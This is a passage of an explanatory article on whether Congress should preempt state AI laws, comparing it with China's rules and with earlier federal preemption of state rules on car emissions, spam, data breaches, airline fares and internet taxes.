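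Chinese companies are regulated too. Since August 2023, companies in China that offer generative AI to the public have had to follow national rules on content and training data, and many must pass a security assessment and register their models. National rules may still be easier to follow than 50 sets of state rules, so China's example is a better argument for a federal standard than for a moratorium.

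The governors' objection that Congress should not remove state protections before it provides its own is also about bargaining. Companies that face strict laws in California, New York and Illinois have reason to accept a federal rule in exchange for relief from those laws, as OpenAI has proposed. If Congress had granted ten years of relief in 2025, they would have had little reason to bargain. The 2026 bills, introduced after that attempt failed, all contain federal rules. But until Congress acts, the legislatures of a few large states make decisions that affect people in other states, who cannot vote them out.

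### What Congress did with earlier technologies

In a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Fu and Phillips-Robins examined what earlier technologies could teach Congress about AI. In two of their main precedents, air safety and car emissions, Congress displaced state rules while creating federal ones. The FRONTIER Act draws its preemption line between developing models and using them, about where Fu and Phillips-Robins would.

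The car precedent is a compromise between a ceiling and a floor. Only California may seek permission for stricter limits, but since 1977 other states have been able to copy them, so carmakers never have to meet more than two standards. Congress could do the same for AI products such as companion chatbots. This approach would work badly for rules on training, because a carmaker can build two engines, but a developer that trains a single model would have to apply the stricter standard to the whole country.

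Congress has used the other designs as well. In 2003 it passed a national spam law that was largely a ceiling. The law displaced most state spam laws, including a stricter one that California was about to enforce, and left states only their rules against false and deceptive messages. Critics complained that it legalized spam as long as the sender offered a way to unsubscribe. Federal laws on medical and financial privacy are mostly floors. Congress never passed a general law on data breaches. California first required companies to tell people about stolen data in 2003, and by 2018 every state had a similar law. Companies have coped with the differences, though they have asked Congress for a single standard for years.

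Congress has less often preempted state laws without setting a federal rule in their place, and the main examples concern prices and taxes more than safety. When it deregulated airlines in 1978, it also barred states from regulating fares so that competition would set them. The closest match to the June draft's three-year freeze is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped states from introducing new taxes on internet access for three years while a commission studied the question. Congress extended the ban several times and made it permanent in 2016.
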